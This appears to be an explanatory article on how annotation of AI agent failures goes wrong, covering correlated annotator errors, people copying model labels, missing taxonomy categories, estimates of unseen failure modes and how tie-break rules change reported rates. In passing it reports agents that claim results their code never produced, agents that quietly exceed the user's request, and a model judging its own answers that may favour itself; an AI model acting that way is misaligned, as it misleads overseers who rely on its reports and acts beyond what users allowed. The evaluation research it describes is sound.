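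Estimating the error rates from the same labels can make this worse. If three similar models share a misreading that a human annotator avoids, the models outvote the person. The method then treats their answer as probably true, lowers its estimate of the person's accuracy, and gives the models more weight in the next round. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods which assume independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when the annotators share a persistent bias.

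On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On one other dataset, it beat the vote by 89.5% to 88.7%. If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote should have reached about 94% on the main dataset. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct labels, raised accuracy only to 72.2%.

With only one person and one model, the method can't produce estimates without further assumptions. Their yes-or-no labels give a table of four counts, which contains three independent proportions, but the method has five unknowns: the prevalence of the failure mode and two error rates for each annotator. With a third annotator, there are seven independent proportions and seven unknowns, so estimation is possible, but the labels can't also be used to test whether the annotators' errors are independent.

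### People who see the model's answer first

A person who reads the model's label before choosing their own may copy some of its mistakes. In the opening example, if the person copies the model on half of the traces and judges the rest independently, agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.68, which matches the right-hand column. All of the extra agreement comes from copying, and the person still mislabels 20% of the traces.

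How often people copy a model's label depends partly on how much effort it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had given to tables of emissions data. Some only had to mark wrong labels, while others also had to supply the right ones. Those who had to supply the right labels made significantly fewer corrections and left more errors in place, but they also changed fewer labels that were already right. Annotators' attitudes towards AI also affected how they responded to its labels, even though the task was objective.

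More reassuringly, the accuracy of the AI labels on the first three screens did not affect how people treated the next seven tables, so a good start did not make them careless. But the tables were much easier to check than an agent's trace. If the effort of correcting a table leads people to accept errors, the effort of searching a whole trace for a better answer could lead them to do so more often. This might have happened to the annotators who checked a model's proposals for Liang and colleagues.

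It can be hard to tell whether reviewers saw the model's answers. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) collected 225 traces from agents that handle industrial maintenance tasks, such as looking for anomalies in a chiller's sensor data. A model judge and a human reviewer each marked "hallucinations", meaning statements or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role did not support. The paper describes the human reviewers as blind to the model's judgements.

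Under the detailed protocol, however, each reviewer received the trace as a PDF that included the model's evaluation, with the type of hallucination and its predicted location. Reviewers were told to ignore the evaluation "initially", make an independent assessment, and then compare the two. A review under this protocol was not blind. The two descriptions would be compatible if someone had hidden the evaluation during the first assessment, but the protocol doesn't mention this.

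The reviewers did not simply copy the model. In 48 of 224 traces, they disagreed with it about whether a hallucination was present, and in 36 of those the model had reported one that they rejected. Kappa was a modest 0.456, and this is probably an upper estimate of what blind reviewers would have reached, since seeing the model's answers is more likely to have increased agreement than reduced it. In 82 of the 141 traces where both found a hallucination, the reviewers and the model chose exactly the same set of types.

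Measuring the effect would require a comparison group. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers coded quotations with model suggestions in some conditions and without them in others. A team labelling agent failures could do the same with a few dozen traces before deciding whether to show suggestions on the rest.

### Making agreement more informative

The simplest way to prevent a person from copying the model's label is to have them record their own before seeing it. They can change their answer after seeing the model's, provided the team keeps their original label and calculates agreement from it. This method loses much of the time that model suggestions save, and it doesn't fix a misleading codebook or missing evidence.

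Later checks work better when the reviewer also has to produce a label. In the mathematical model of Yang and colleagues, reviewers with a shared bias may approve a wrong label as often as a correct one. When that happens, asking more of them whether the label is right provides no information, but asking for a fresh label can, under some conditions, reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues' system for choosing between such checks reduced the combined penalty for errors and reviewing by 4.65% on average, a modest gain over a system that tracked correctness and bias separately.

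Using models from different developers is easy, and it usually helps more than giving one model several prompts. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The benefit was much smaller in Kohli's panel, where the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs in that panel all combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the panel's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Because models from different developers may not be independent, a team has to measure their overlap on traces with known answers.

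Reviewing a random sample of agreed labels can find errors that reviewing only disagreements would miss, but a small sample gives a weak guarantee. If 10% of agreed labels were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain no errors with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. The computer-use audit sampled 30 agreed runs. Finding no errors in a sample of that size puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate at 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 labels without an error, and 1% takes 299.

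Those limits apply only to errors the reviewer would recognise. If the reviewer shares the original annotators' misunderstanding and overlooks half their errors, 30 clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of 19%. A sample is most useful when the reviewer has better evidence than the annotators had, such as access to the website the agent visited.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, using a sample of items that the same group of people has labelled. A researcher sets one person aside and measures how well that person and the model each agree with the rest of the group. A statistical test shows whether the model does at least as well as the person, within a small margin that allows for the model's lower cost. The researcher repeats this with each person set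 aside in turn. This procedure compares the person and the model with the same reference, which the comparison by Sun and colleagues did not do.

Many datasets can't meet the condition that the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) requires only that each item have three or more human labels, from anyone. This version of the test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three or more human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the test shows that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, rises by less than a set margin, 10% by default. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each. The test often needed only about 100 items. SearchAuditBench has one annotator per trace, which is too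 few for either version of the test.

Neither version compares any label with the truth. If three people each mislabel 20% of traces, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they misread the codebook in the same way, each pair agrees on 84% of traces. A model with the same misreading and error rate also agrees with each of them on 84%, so it passes given enough traces. A better model that mislabels only 10%, with errors unrelated to theirs, agrees with each person on 74%. Replacing one of the three people with this model raises disagreement by about 40%, so the model fails the test that Omar and colleagues propose.

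The test is designed for tasks in which human judgement defines the correct answer, such as rating the quality of a response, and for those tasks the second model would be a poor replacement. But what three readers believe does not determine whether correcting step 12 would have saved a failed run, so a model can fail this test because it is right more often than they are.

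## Why do labelling pipelines miss failures outside the taxonomy?

Annotators who choose from a list of failures can report only what is on it. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, agents sometimes give no action when one is required. The human taxonomy for these runs had categories for invalid and impossible actions, but both assume that the agent tried something. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, found this gap when they independently built a second taxonomy from the same runs, which included a category for doing nothing.

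Measuring agreement would not have exposed the gap. In an invented example, two annotators sort 100 failed runs into the two original categories, invalid actions and impossible actions. Each category fits 40 runs. In the other 20, the agent did nothing, so neither category fits. The annotators disagree on six of the 80 runs that fit a category, and kappa for all 100 then depends on how they handle the other 20.

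| Treatment of the 20 runs that fit no category | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators choose "none of these" | 94% | 0.91 |
| Both choose "impossible action" | 94% | 0.88 |
| Each picks one of the two categories at random | 84% | 0.68 |

Kappa is 0.85 on the 80 runs that fit the taxonomy. The other 20 raise it if both annotators label them the same way, even if they give all 20 the same wrong label. Kappa falls only if the annotators label those runs differently. A low kappa can therefore suggest that a category is missing, but a high kappa is not evidence that the taxonomy is complete. The tests for replacing a human annotator with a model have the same limit, because the people and the model choose from the same categories.

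If annotators instead answer yes or no for each failure mode, they answer "no" to all of them when a run's only failure is unlisted. In the finished dataset, that run looks the same as one in which they found nothing wrong.

### How failures end up without a name

A taxonomy usually comes from a small number of systems. The MAST experts read traces from five systems, all working on programming and mathematics. Li and colleagues later placed 63% of their GitHub failures in types that MAST lacks. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to MAST, argues that no general list can anticipate failures tied to a particular role or subject. Its examples include a programming agent that commits to a greedy strategy (taking the best-looking option at each step) when the problem needs a different method, and a science agent whose calculation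 is consistent but violates a physical law.

Public datasets may also lack whole classes of failure. *Wink* (2026) studies coding agents inside a company where developers use more than a thousand tools connected to the model through a shared protocol. It describes failures involving proprietary tools, old codebases and company-specific workflows as "invisible in public datasets". The claim is plausible, but *Wink* uses it to argue for its own taxonomy and doesn't count the failures that public datasets miss. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' reports and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. A taxonomy of agent errors may have no category for those failures.

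Making annotators choose from a fixed set of labels hides failures that fit none of them. Who&When required annotators to name an agent even when none was clearly at fault. In the computer-use audit, annotators could record that a run didn't fit the taxonomy, and 4.9% of the genuine failures fit none of its nine categories. Without that option, annotators would have had to put those runs into one of the nine, and readers of the results couldn't have known. An "other" option works only if annotators also write down what they saw and someone reads the notes.

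Even a list that covers every possible case can leave failures unnamed if its categories are too broad. In *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models grouped 1,244 failures by cause and wrote 536 descriptions. These descriptions distinguish agents that plan an action without taking it from agents that finish the work but stop before delivering the file. Both would count as "incomplete work" on a coarser list. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Some agents switched rapidly between turning pages and resetting the search, without learning from either, and this was grouped with quite different faults under "inefficient plan" in the human taxonomy.

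Model annotators often receive the taxonomy in their prompt and can choose only from its categories. *AgentRx* (2026), for instance, uses a checklist compiled by hand from a fixed taxonomy. A taxonomy can also lead a model to find failures that aren't there. Cemri and colleagues gave models a taxonomy and asked them to predict whether a run had succeeded. When the models had to check the run against each code before predicting, accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points because they predicted failure for runs that had succeeded.

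### Shorter lists and higher agreement

Teams that revise a taxonomy to raise agreement have a reason to remove the distinctions that cause disagreement. Suppose two annotators label 100 runs and agree on every run in a group of 60. In the other 40, the agent repeats an action. Each annotator labels 20 of these runs as planning loops and 20 as feedback-blind no-ops, but they choose the same label for only 22 of the 40. Kappa over all 100 runs is 0.68. If the team merges the two categories into "repeated action", kappa rises to 1.00, even though nobody has read the traces more carefully.

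Merging the two categories may well be justified, since 22 matches out of 40 is hardly better than chance. But the failures are still distinct and probably need different repairs, because one agent ignores what the screen shows while the other has no new approaches to try. After the merger, annotators will not try to tell them apart, even when a trace contains enough evidence to do so.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts independently labelled 50 of 800 runs by agents doing research tasks, then added, merged or clarified categories until they reached consensus. Merging categories is an easy way to reach consensus, so this procedure can shorten the list, though it doesn't have to because the experts could also add categories.

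AdaMAST, the system that Cemri and colleagues built to generate taxonomies, tends to shorten its lists of codes when it revises them. Its editing step can merge, add or rename codes. In 32 recorded cases, the first round of refinement shortened 21 lists, lengthened two and left nine the same length. Many of the lost codes may have been duplicates, so a shorter list can be better.

A taxonomy can also lose categories during design. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of anomalies in agent runs, uses five of eight candidate types, so annotators cannot record the other three under their own names, even when they are clear in a trace.

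### Evidence that the annotators never saw

A category can be on the list and still go unused because the trace does not contain the evidence for it. One example is *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which studied how agents respond when the same actions appear under different tool definitions, such as one large tool or many small ones. Software decoded each call and used fixed rules to assign every failed run to one of seven failure modes.

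To check these automatic labels, Liu and colleagues sampled 150 failed runs. They removed the agent's name, the version of the tool definitions, the outcome, the automatic label and the decoding software's flags. Three models (Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama) independently assigned one of the seven modes to each run. At least two of the three agreed on 88% of the runs.

Two of the modes accounted for 45 of the 150 automatic labels, but none of the models ever chose either one. One was "transaction handle", in which the agent breaks a procedure for opening, filling in and confirming a transaction. The other was "rejected and stuck", in which the software rejects at least one call and the agent completes too few actions. The rules for both depend on the missing flags. Another mode, "under-execution", also means too few actions, but without a rejected call. An annotator who cannot see whether the software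 rejected a call cannot tell it from "rejected and stuck".

The models reached a majority label for 132 runs (88%) but not for the other 18. Even if all 18 came from the two unused modes, the other 27 runs from those modes received a majority label that contradicted the automatic one. For runs in the other five modes, the majority matched the automatic label 77% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the majority matched the automatic label in only 51% to 61% of the 132 runs, which the 88% figure does not show.

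Liu and colleagues describe this as a check against language models, not human validation, and use the modes only to compare overall patterns of error. The automatic labels could contain mistakes too. But for these two modes, the annotators lacked the recorded software events available to the rules. People reading the same edited runs would have had the same difficulty, even with a longer list of modes or better definitions.

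Annotators also lack evidence when a team gives them only the agent's report. An agent doing research can report a result its code never produced or describe a method it never ran. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* notes that many such failures leave no sign in the report, so its model judge compares the report with the code, logs and other files.

Some failures are visible only across many runs. *Taxi* (2026) describes "soft failures" that never raise an error, such as the same unnecessary step in thousands of independent runs. In a single trace, that step looks harmless, so an annotator who reads one trace at a time has little reason to mark it. *Taxi* proposes giving users a queryable overview of all the traces. It also mentions agents that quietly go beyond what the user asked for. If one of these agents completes its task, a team that labels only failed runs will never read the trace.

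### The chance of missing a rare failure mode

Even when readers are attentive and have full evidence, a taxonomy can omit a failure mode because the sample used to build it did not contain that mode. If the mode occurs in a share p of all failures and a team reads n randomly chosen failures, the probability that none of them contains the mode is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The MAST experts read 150 traces while drafting their taxonomy and labelled 15 across its three revision rounds. A mode that occurs in 1% of failures has a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of being absent from 150 traces and an 86% chance of being absent from 15. A team would need 299 traces to have a 95% chance of including the mode at least once.

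Readers also have to recognise the failure mode. If they notice it in only half of the traces that contain it, the chance of missing it entirely in 150 traces rises to 47%. A single example may not be enough, since it can look like an accident, and the probability that the mode occurs at most once in 150 traces is 56%.

The risk of missing a failure mode grows with the number of rare modes. If 20 modes each occur in 1% of failures, a team reading 150 traces would miss four or five modes on average, and would almost certainly miss at least one.

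All of this assumes a random sample of the failures the team cares about. If the team collects traces from only five systems, it will never see a failure mode that depends on a tool used only by a sixth, however many of those traces it reads.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch animals and want to know how many species they missed. I. J. Good published what is now called the Good-Turing estimate for this problem in 1953. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species is approximately the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

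For agent failures, the species are failure modes. Suppose a team describes 150 failures in its own words, groups the descriptions, and finds 15 modes, with one mode per failure. Six modes occur once, three occur twice, and the other six account for 138 failures. The estimate is 6/150, or 4%, so about one in 25 further failures should show a mode that the team has not yet seen. The team came close to missing the modes it saw only once, so if there are many of them, it probably missed others entirely.

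The Chao1 estimator uses the number of failure modes seen once and the number seen twice to estimate how many remain unseen. A common form divides the square of the first number by twice the second, which gives 6² / (2 × 3) = 6 unseen modes here. The Good-Toulmin estimator predicts how many new modes a larger sample would reveal, which is between one and two for another 50 failures.

These figures are rough. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how many theorems language models know, reports that the Good-Turing estimate has extremely high variance. A standard large-sample formula gives the 4% in this example a 95% interval from zero to about 8.5%. The estimate is still useful to a team deciding whether to read another 50 traces.

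The result also depends on what counts as one failure mode. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a strict rule for grouping short texts put nearly every text in its own category. Different wordings of the same idea counted as separate discoveries, so the estimated chance of finding something new stayed close to 1. With three very broad categories, each will soon occur many times, the estimate will fall to zero, and the list will seem complete although it distinguishes very little.

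The estimate needs free descriptions of failures. If annotators have to choose from a fixed list, they label a new failure as another example of an old category or as another "none". The failure never appears as a category seen once, so in the estimate it counts as evidence that the list is complete.

Taxonomies that models build from traces have many rare entries. In the AdaMAST runs that Cemri and colleagues examined, the most common fifth of the codes accounted for about 60% to 80% of all labels, and the remaining labels were spread thinly across the other codes. The 536 descriptions from Huang and colleagues cover an average of 2.3 failures each, which suggests that further searching would have produced more descriptions, at least at that level of detail.

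### When researchers stop reading

Most teams decide a taxonomy is finished without estimating what they have missed. In grounded theory, which Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967, researchers stop at "theoretical saturation", when new material no longer changes the categories or the relations between them. The MAST experts followed this rule.

A run of traces with no new failure modes is weaker evidence that the taxonomy is complete than it seems. If unseen modes still account for 4% of failures, a batch of 30 traces will contain none of them with probability 29%, and two consecutive batches will contain none with probability 9%. A team that checks after every batch also has many chances to stop too early. The Good-Turing estimate uses the whole sample to estimate the share of failures with unseen modes, whereas a saturation check gives only a yes or no that depends on the size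 of the last batch.

Saturation also depends on the reader. If someone starts fitting every new observation into familiar categories, the list stops growing even though the traces still contain new behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested something close to this with AutoTraceGT, the program that built their taxonomies. In AutoTraceGT, a model manages the codebook and normally tries to merge a new category into an existing one before adding it. When the team told the model to weigh merging and adding equally, the share of its decisions that were additions stayed almost the same, rising from 12.5% to 12.9%. Both versions met the program's stopping rule, but the normal version produced 20 categories and the changed version produced 26.

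The rule stops the program when additions make up less than 20% of the model's decisions in each of two consecutive rounds, usually of 30 traces each. This is a percentage of decisions about categories, so it doesn't estimate the share of failures that remain unnamed. In twelve runs on software tasks, the final percentage had a median of 5.6% and reached 16.7% in one run. Lowering the threshold to 10% made one model read seven more batches on average. Lu and colleagues chose 20% as the smallest threshold that let the program finish within a reasonable computing budget on every dataset, and they say it is not identical to saturation as social scientists understand it.

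They also compared ways of choosing which traces to read next. Choosing them based on the current codebook gave about 0.99 coverage by the Chao1 method and fewer rare categories, but took longer to settle. Random selection reached the stopping point soonest and became the default. This was reasonable given the cost, but stopping sooner doesn't mean that random selection found more.

### Notes before categories

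Open coding, the first stage of grounded theory, is the usual way to look for failures that nobody has named. A reader describes each incident freely, as the MAST experts did, and only then groups the descriptions into categories.

AutoTraceGT uses language models for this work. The first model reads a trace in sections of up to 50 messages and passes a memo from one section to the next. For each notable pattern of behaviour, it writes a code of two to five words, records the steps involved and copies a short quotation as evidence. It is instructed to describe behaviour, such as persisting through failed validation, rather than just name the tool the agent called.

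A second model groups the codes from a batch of traces into categories, and records how they relate to each other and whether each came from successful runs, failed runs or both. The codebook manager compares these categories with the existing list, and can add, merge, split or flag them. Once the list has settled, a final model arranges the categories around a central one and writes an account of how the agents fail.

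Every category is linked to the quotations it came from, so a person can check why it exists. The whole process cost between $0.74 and $1.91 for each of three codebooks built with GPT-5-mini. A team can therefore afford to repeat the search with other models, which is useful because one model may consistently miss certain kinds of failure.

To see how much AutoTraceGT would find, Lu and colleagues ran it on 200 failed runs that already had human explanations and a human taxonomy. They used GPT-5 to decide which categories matched. The table's first two percentage columns give the share of human failure modes that each method recovered. The single-pass method used the same model to read as many traces as would fit into its input at once. The last column gives the share of runs whose human explanation matched an AutoTraceGT category.

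| Benchmark | Human modes recovered by AutoTraceGT | Recovered in a single pass | Human explanations covered by AutoTraceGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% |

The percentages seem approximate, since the human taxonomy for GAIA has 11 modes and no whole number of them comes to 73.7%. Even so, reading in rounds clearly recovered more than a single pass did. But the program still missed between a tenth and a quarter of what people had found, and on GAIA its categories did not cover 42% of the human explanations. An open search by a model can therefore add to the human list, but is a poor replacement for it.

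### Checking the proposed additions

Seventeen of AutoTraceGT's categories matched nothing in the human taxonomies. One came from GAIA, where agents announced a new plan and then carried on as before. The human taxonomy for GAIA sorts failures by the part of the agent's thinking that went wrong, such as planning or action, and has no category for a mismatch between the two.

Two graduate students reviewed all 17 categories, reading each definition, extracts from the traces with the surrounding context, and the program's memos. They judged that every category described real behaviour, and both called 14 of them failures. Lu and colleagues describe the other three as behaviour that accompanies failure without being a failure mode, but their counts by annotator imply that the students agreed on that reading for only one of the three and disagreed about the other two.

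This is good evidence that the program did not invent the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the categories are useful. The program selected the extracts and explanations the students saw, and it produced every category they reviewed. A few deliberately false categories would have shown whether the students were willing to reject any. The students also didn't label new traces with the 17 categories, so nobody knows how common these failures are or whether annotators could apply the definitions consistently.

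Whether the 17 categories are new depends on how GPT-5 matched machine categories to human ones. The students also compared 100 pairs of human and machine categories, about half of which GPT-5 had labelled as matches, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74. They jointly overruled GPT-5 on eight pairs, seven of which they judged to be matches when GPT-5 had not. Some of the 17 may therefore be human failure modes under other names. Lu and colleagues recommend treating discovered categories as hypotheses for people to review.

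After a model reads a trace and explains the failure, Huang and colleagues test the explanation by running the same agent on new tasks. Their program builds these tasks to keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. If an agent computed a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a new task might ask it to query a database and save the result. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks, the program treats it as a habit of the agent rather than a quirk of one task. A model still decides whether the error is the same, but the agent's new behaviour can contradict the first explanation.

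A description also has to exclude similar failures. The program compares each group of failures with its nearest neighbours outside it, and accepts a description only if a model judges that it fits every member and none of the neighbours. People agreed that 90.0% of the resulting descriptions fit their assigned failures, and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar alternatives. They wrongly accepted the other one in six or so, which makes the finer distinctions less reliable than the 90% suggests. A new failure may match several descriptions or none, so those that match none at least remain visible.

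### A taxonomy for each system

General lists may miss failures particular to one system, which can be addressed by building a separate list for each system. AdaMAST uses language models to build such a list from the system's own traces. It groups the failure codes by where a fix would be made: the software around the agents, a particular agent's role, or knowledge of the subject. An agent system without separate roles gets no role codes.

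AdaMAST draws only the role codes entirely from the traces. For the first and third groups, a model first suggests likely failures, and AdaMAST keeps those that the traces support. It then removes duplicates and checks for gaps. Across 203 recorded cases, the finished lists ranged from 6 to 54 codes, with a median of 20.

Before anyone uses a list of failure codes, four model annotators apply it to new traces, five at a time. They first look for errors independently, then keep only those that at least two of the four support, and then choose codes. The list passes if kappa for broad areas of failure averages at least 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. A failure that only one annotator noticed therefore never gets a code, even though it may be the kind that needs a new category. Cemri and colleagues state that the test shows the codes are used consistently, not that they are correct.

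Correctness was tested on 117 TRAIL traces that four experts had labelled. A panel of models using the AdaMAST list agreed with the experts on broad areas of failure at a kappa of 0.682. The same panel with the same prompts reached 0.516 using TRAIL's own 20 categories. The higher agreement suggests that models can apply the generated codes more easily. It can't show that the codes fill gaps in TRAIL, because the experts had used TRAIL's categories. If an agent failed in a way that those categories left out, finding that failure would not raise a model's agreement score.

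Separate lists make results hard to compare. Cemri and colleagues measured the overlap between lists for six domains by dividing the number of codes two lists shared by the number of distinct codes across both, and the average was 0.14. At that level, two lists of 20 codes share about five, and a developer could compare the two systems on little else. When they reduced each list to general failures, such as looping or running out of context, the overlap rose to 0.50.

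Low overlap between the lists is partly evidence for the paper's argument and partly a product of the method. AdaMAST is designed to write codes for a particular subject, so its lists for competitive programming and market negotiation would be expected to differ. Building several lists independently for the same system would show how much of the difference comes from the systems and how much from chance in the process.

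The AdaMAST codes have so far been only modestly more useful in practice than MAST's fixed list. When a coding agent reviewed its own work against a list of failures, it solved 35 of 50 software problems with the AdaMAST codes and 34 with MAST. Using the AdaMAST codes to choose the best of five attempts at command-line tasks gave results 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points better than using MAST. A team that needs to compare systems could keep a short common list for the comparison and add local codes beneath it for unusual failures.

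### Criteria that change during labelling

Annotators also work out what counts as a failure while they label. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading leads them to revise those criteria. A codebook written entirely in advance will therefore leave out some of what its users come to regard as failure.

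AutoTraceGT's record of changes shows how one category widened to absorb others. In the first version of one codebook, "edit application errors" covered edits that the software rejected or that immediately broke the code, including edits to the wrong file. It had nine examples. The codebook manager extended the definition in two later versions and merged ten proposed categories into it, including speculative edits and duplicated code. By the tenth version, it had 84 examples. The record includes a written reason for each merger, so a reader who disagrees with one can recover the narrower category.

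AdaMAST can revise its list of failure codes while the agent itself is changing. In one experiment, a program repeatedly redesigned a group of agents that solved mathematics problems, and AdaMAST revised its codes as new failures appeared. The list began with 36 codes and ended with 16. A fixed list would have missed failures that the new designs introduced. But AdaMAST revises the codes using recent traces, so older traces keep labels from an earlier list unless someone relabels them.

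A failure mode added to the taxonomy halfway through a project may also have occurred in the traces already labelled. If the team doesn't reread those traces, the dataset will contain "no" labels from annotators who didn't know the category. One solution is to freeze the codebook before the main round of labelling, collect new observations under "other", and then apply the revised codebook to every trace. At the pace of the Who&When experts, rereading 75 traces would take one person about 34 hours.

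## How do labelling choices change reported failure rates?

Even when annotators apply a finished codebook to every trace, the same agent behaviour can produce different failure rates depending on which runs they count as failures. In their computer-use audit, Dong and colleagues labelled 43 of 122 genuine failures (35.2%) as planning errors. Benchmarks had scored 150 runs as failures, but the team excluded 28 because the verdict was wrong or the evidence unclear. If the team had kept all 150, the share would have been between 28.7%, with none of the 28 labelled as planning errors, and 47.3%, with all of them labelled that way.

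### When a failure fits several categories

The audit assigned each run one category, choosing the earliest failure when categories overlapped. Beesetty measured how much this kind of rule can matter. He used Claude Sonnet 5 to inspect each wrong answer to a maths problem for evidence of three kinds of failure. In Compositional Collapse, a model identifies a detail but then drops or misuses it. In Reasoning Drift, the early steps are right but a later error spreads through the rest. Format Instability covers answers that break a required format. Answers with no evidence of any of these went into a fourth category.

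Collapse and Drift overlap almost by definition. A model that starts correctly and then forgets that a rate changes halfway through fits both. Of the 1,546 wrong answers, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of those the pair was Collapse and Drift. To leave one label per answer, a program checked the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Beesetty's published figures imply this breakdown:

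| Evidence the inspector found | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4% |
| Drift only | 14.9% |
| Collapse and Drift | 49.2% |
| Another combination | 0.9% |
| None | 8.5% |

When a failure fits more than one category, the order of the checks decides its label. Collapse accounts for 76.4% of failures if the program checks for it first and 26.4% if it checks for it last. Drift's share ranges from 64.7% to 14.9% in the same two cases. Six orders can give different results, and Collapse is the most common category in three of them and Drift in the other three. Beesetty originally checked for Collapse first and found that it was the most common failure in all twelve models. When he swapped the checks for Collapse and Drift, Drift was the most common in eleven of them.

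The order of the categories can also reverse a comparison between models. With Collapse first, it accounts for 90.2% of the failures of Neural-Chat-7b, a small open-weight model, and 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. With Drift first, Drift accounts for 73.9% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures, leaving at most 26.1% for Collapse, while Collapse still accounts for 51.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. The Collapse share falls more for Neural-Chat-7b, the weaker model, because 72.3% of its failures had evidence for several categories, compared with 10.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. The 10.9% figure may make Claude Sonnet 5 look better than it is, since the model was inspecting its own answers and could have resolved doubtful cases in its own favour.

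Four of the twelve models got fewer than 10% of the problems right and produced almost half of the failures. Without them, the share of failures with evidence for several categories falls to 38.7%, which is still enough to change the leading category.

One remedy is to report, for each category, the share of failures with any evidence for it. These shares add up to more than 100%, but they don't depend on the order. For Collapse, they ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. The shares still depend on the inspector's prompt, and the native speakers did not reproduce the Collapse labels it produced. Changing the order requires no new labelling, only another pass over the evidence already collected, so a team that assigns one label per failure should try it.

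When failure categories overlap and annotators must choose one without a written rule, they may choose differently. In an example from *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, an agent answered that its tools could not determine the country of a member of Gujarat's legislative assembly. Given identical definitions, gpt-oss-120b labelled this an empty prediction and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact or entity. Both labels are defensible, because the agent gave no answer and therefore also failed to give the right one. A team that used only one of these models would have unknowingly adopted that model's way of choosing between the two categories.

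If annotators can give a trace several labels, they don't need a tie-break to choose one, but "40% of failures" becomes ambiguous because it could mean 40% of failed traces or 40% of all errors. Suppose 40 of 100 failed traces contain a planning error, and annotators mark 250 errors in all, counting each type of error at most once per trace. Planning errors then occur in 40% of failed traces but make up 16% of the errors.

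Missing traces also change the denominator. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, applies the MAST taxonomy only to failed runs with a usable trace. Runs without one still count as failures in the success rate. Excluding them from the taxonomy is reasonable because they can't be labelled, but they may fail for different reasons from the rest. If 20 of 100 failed runs have no usable trace and 32 of the other 80 are planning errors, the reported share of planning errors is 40%, but the share across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 52%.

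### When the task is at fault

Beesetty's inspector marked Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first native speakers did. Splitting the answers by language and then by problem showed that most of the excess came from one group of two problems, where the ratio was 4.18, compared with 1.17 elsewhere.

The two problems ask what share of puppies have spots. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies are spotted. The reference answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations mention the 13 puppies but leave out the spots, so a model that reads them correctly gets 99 out of 900, or 11%. None of the twelve models matched the reference answer in either language.

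The inspector had the 89% as its reference and judged that in most of these answers the model had noticed a detail and then misused it. It marked Collapse in 27 of the 32 reviewed Bengali and Chinese answers, while the first native speakers marked it in 4 and the second in 8. One reviewer wrote, without being asked, that the text never mentioned the spots, so the statistics had counted a translation fault as a reasoning failure.

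The deleted words do not explain the whole gap. In the other languages, the inspector still marked Collapse in 76.0% of answers to these two problems, while the native speakers marked it in 28.0%. Most of those answers were in Telugu, so the remaining gap could reflect one strict reviewer.

A program that compared the numbers in each translation had already found a different fault in a Chinese problem about apartments, where "eight vacant in each complex" had become "all vacant". This changed the answer from 40 to 500. The program could not find the missing spots because every number in those problems was intact. Beesetty found them only because people and the inspector disagreed so much about the same few items.

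Wrong verdicts on agents' work can be just as concentrated. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. An agent extracts data from several sources, loads it into a warehouse, and writes SQL queries that transform it into specified tables. A script compares each finished table with a stored answer, and the table passes only if every column matches. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 46 of the 203 tables correctly, or 22.66%.

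The team examined the 81 tasks in which the agent produced tables that failed the comparison. Those tables contained 660 mismatched columns. For each task, a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, read the specification, the source data, the first agent's SQL and the stored answer. It looked for the cause of each mismatch and tried to write a query that reproduced the stored answer exactly. It succeeded for 630 columns. A data engineer then checked every diagnosis and assigned it a category.

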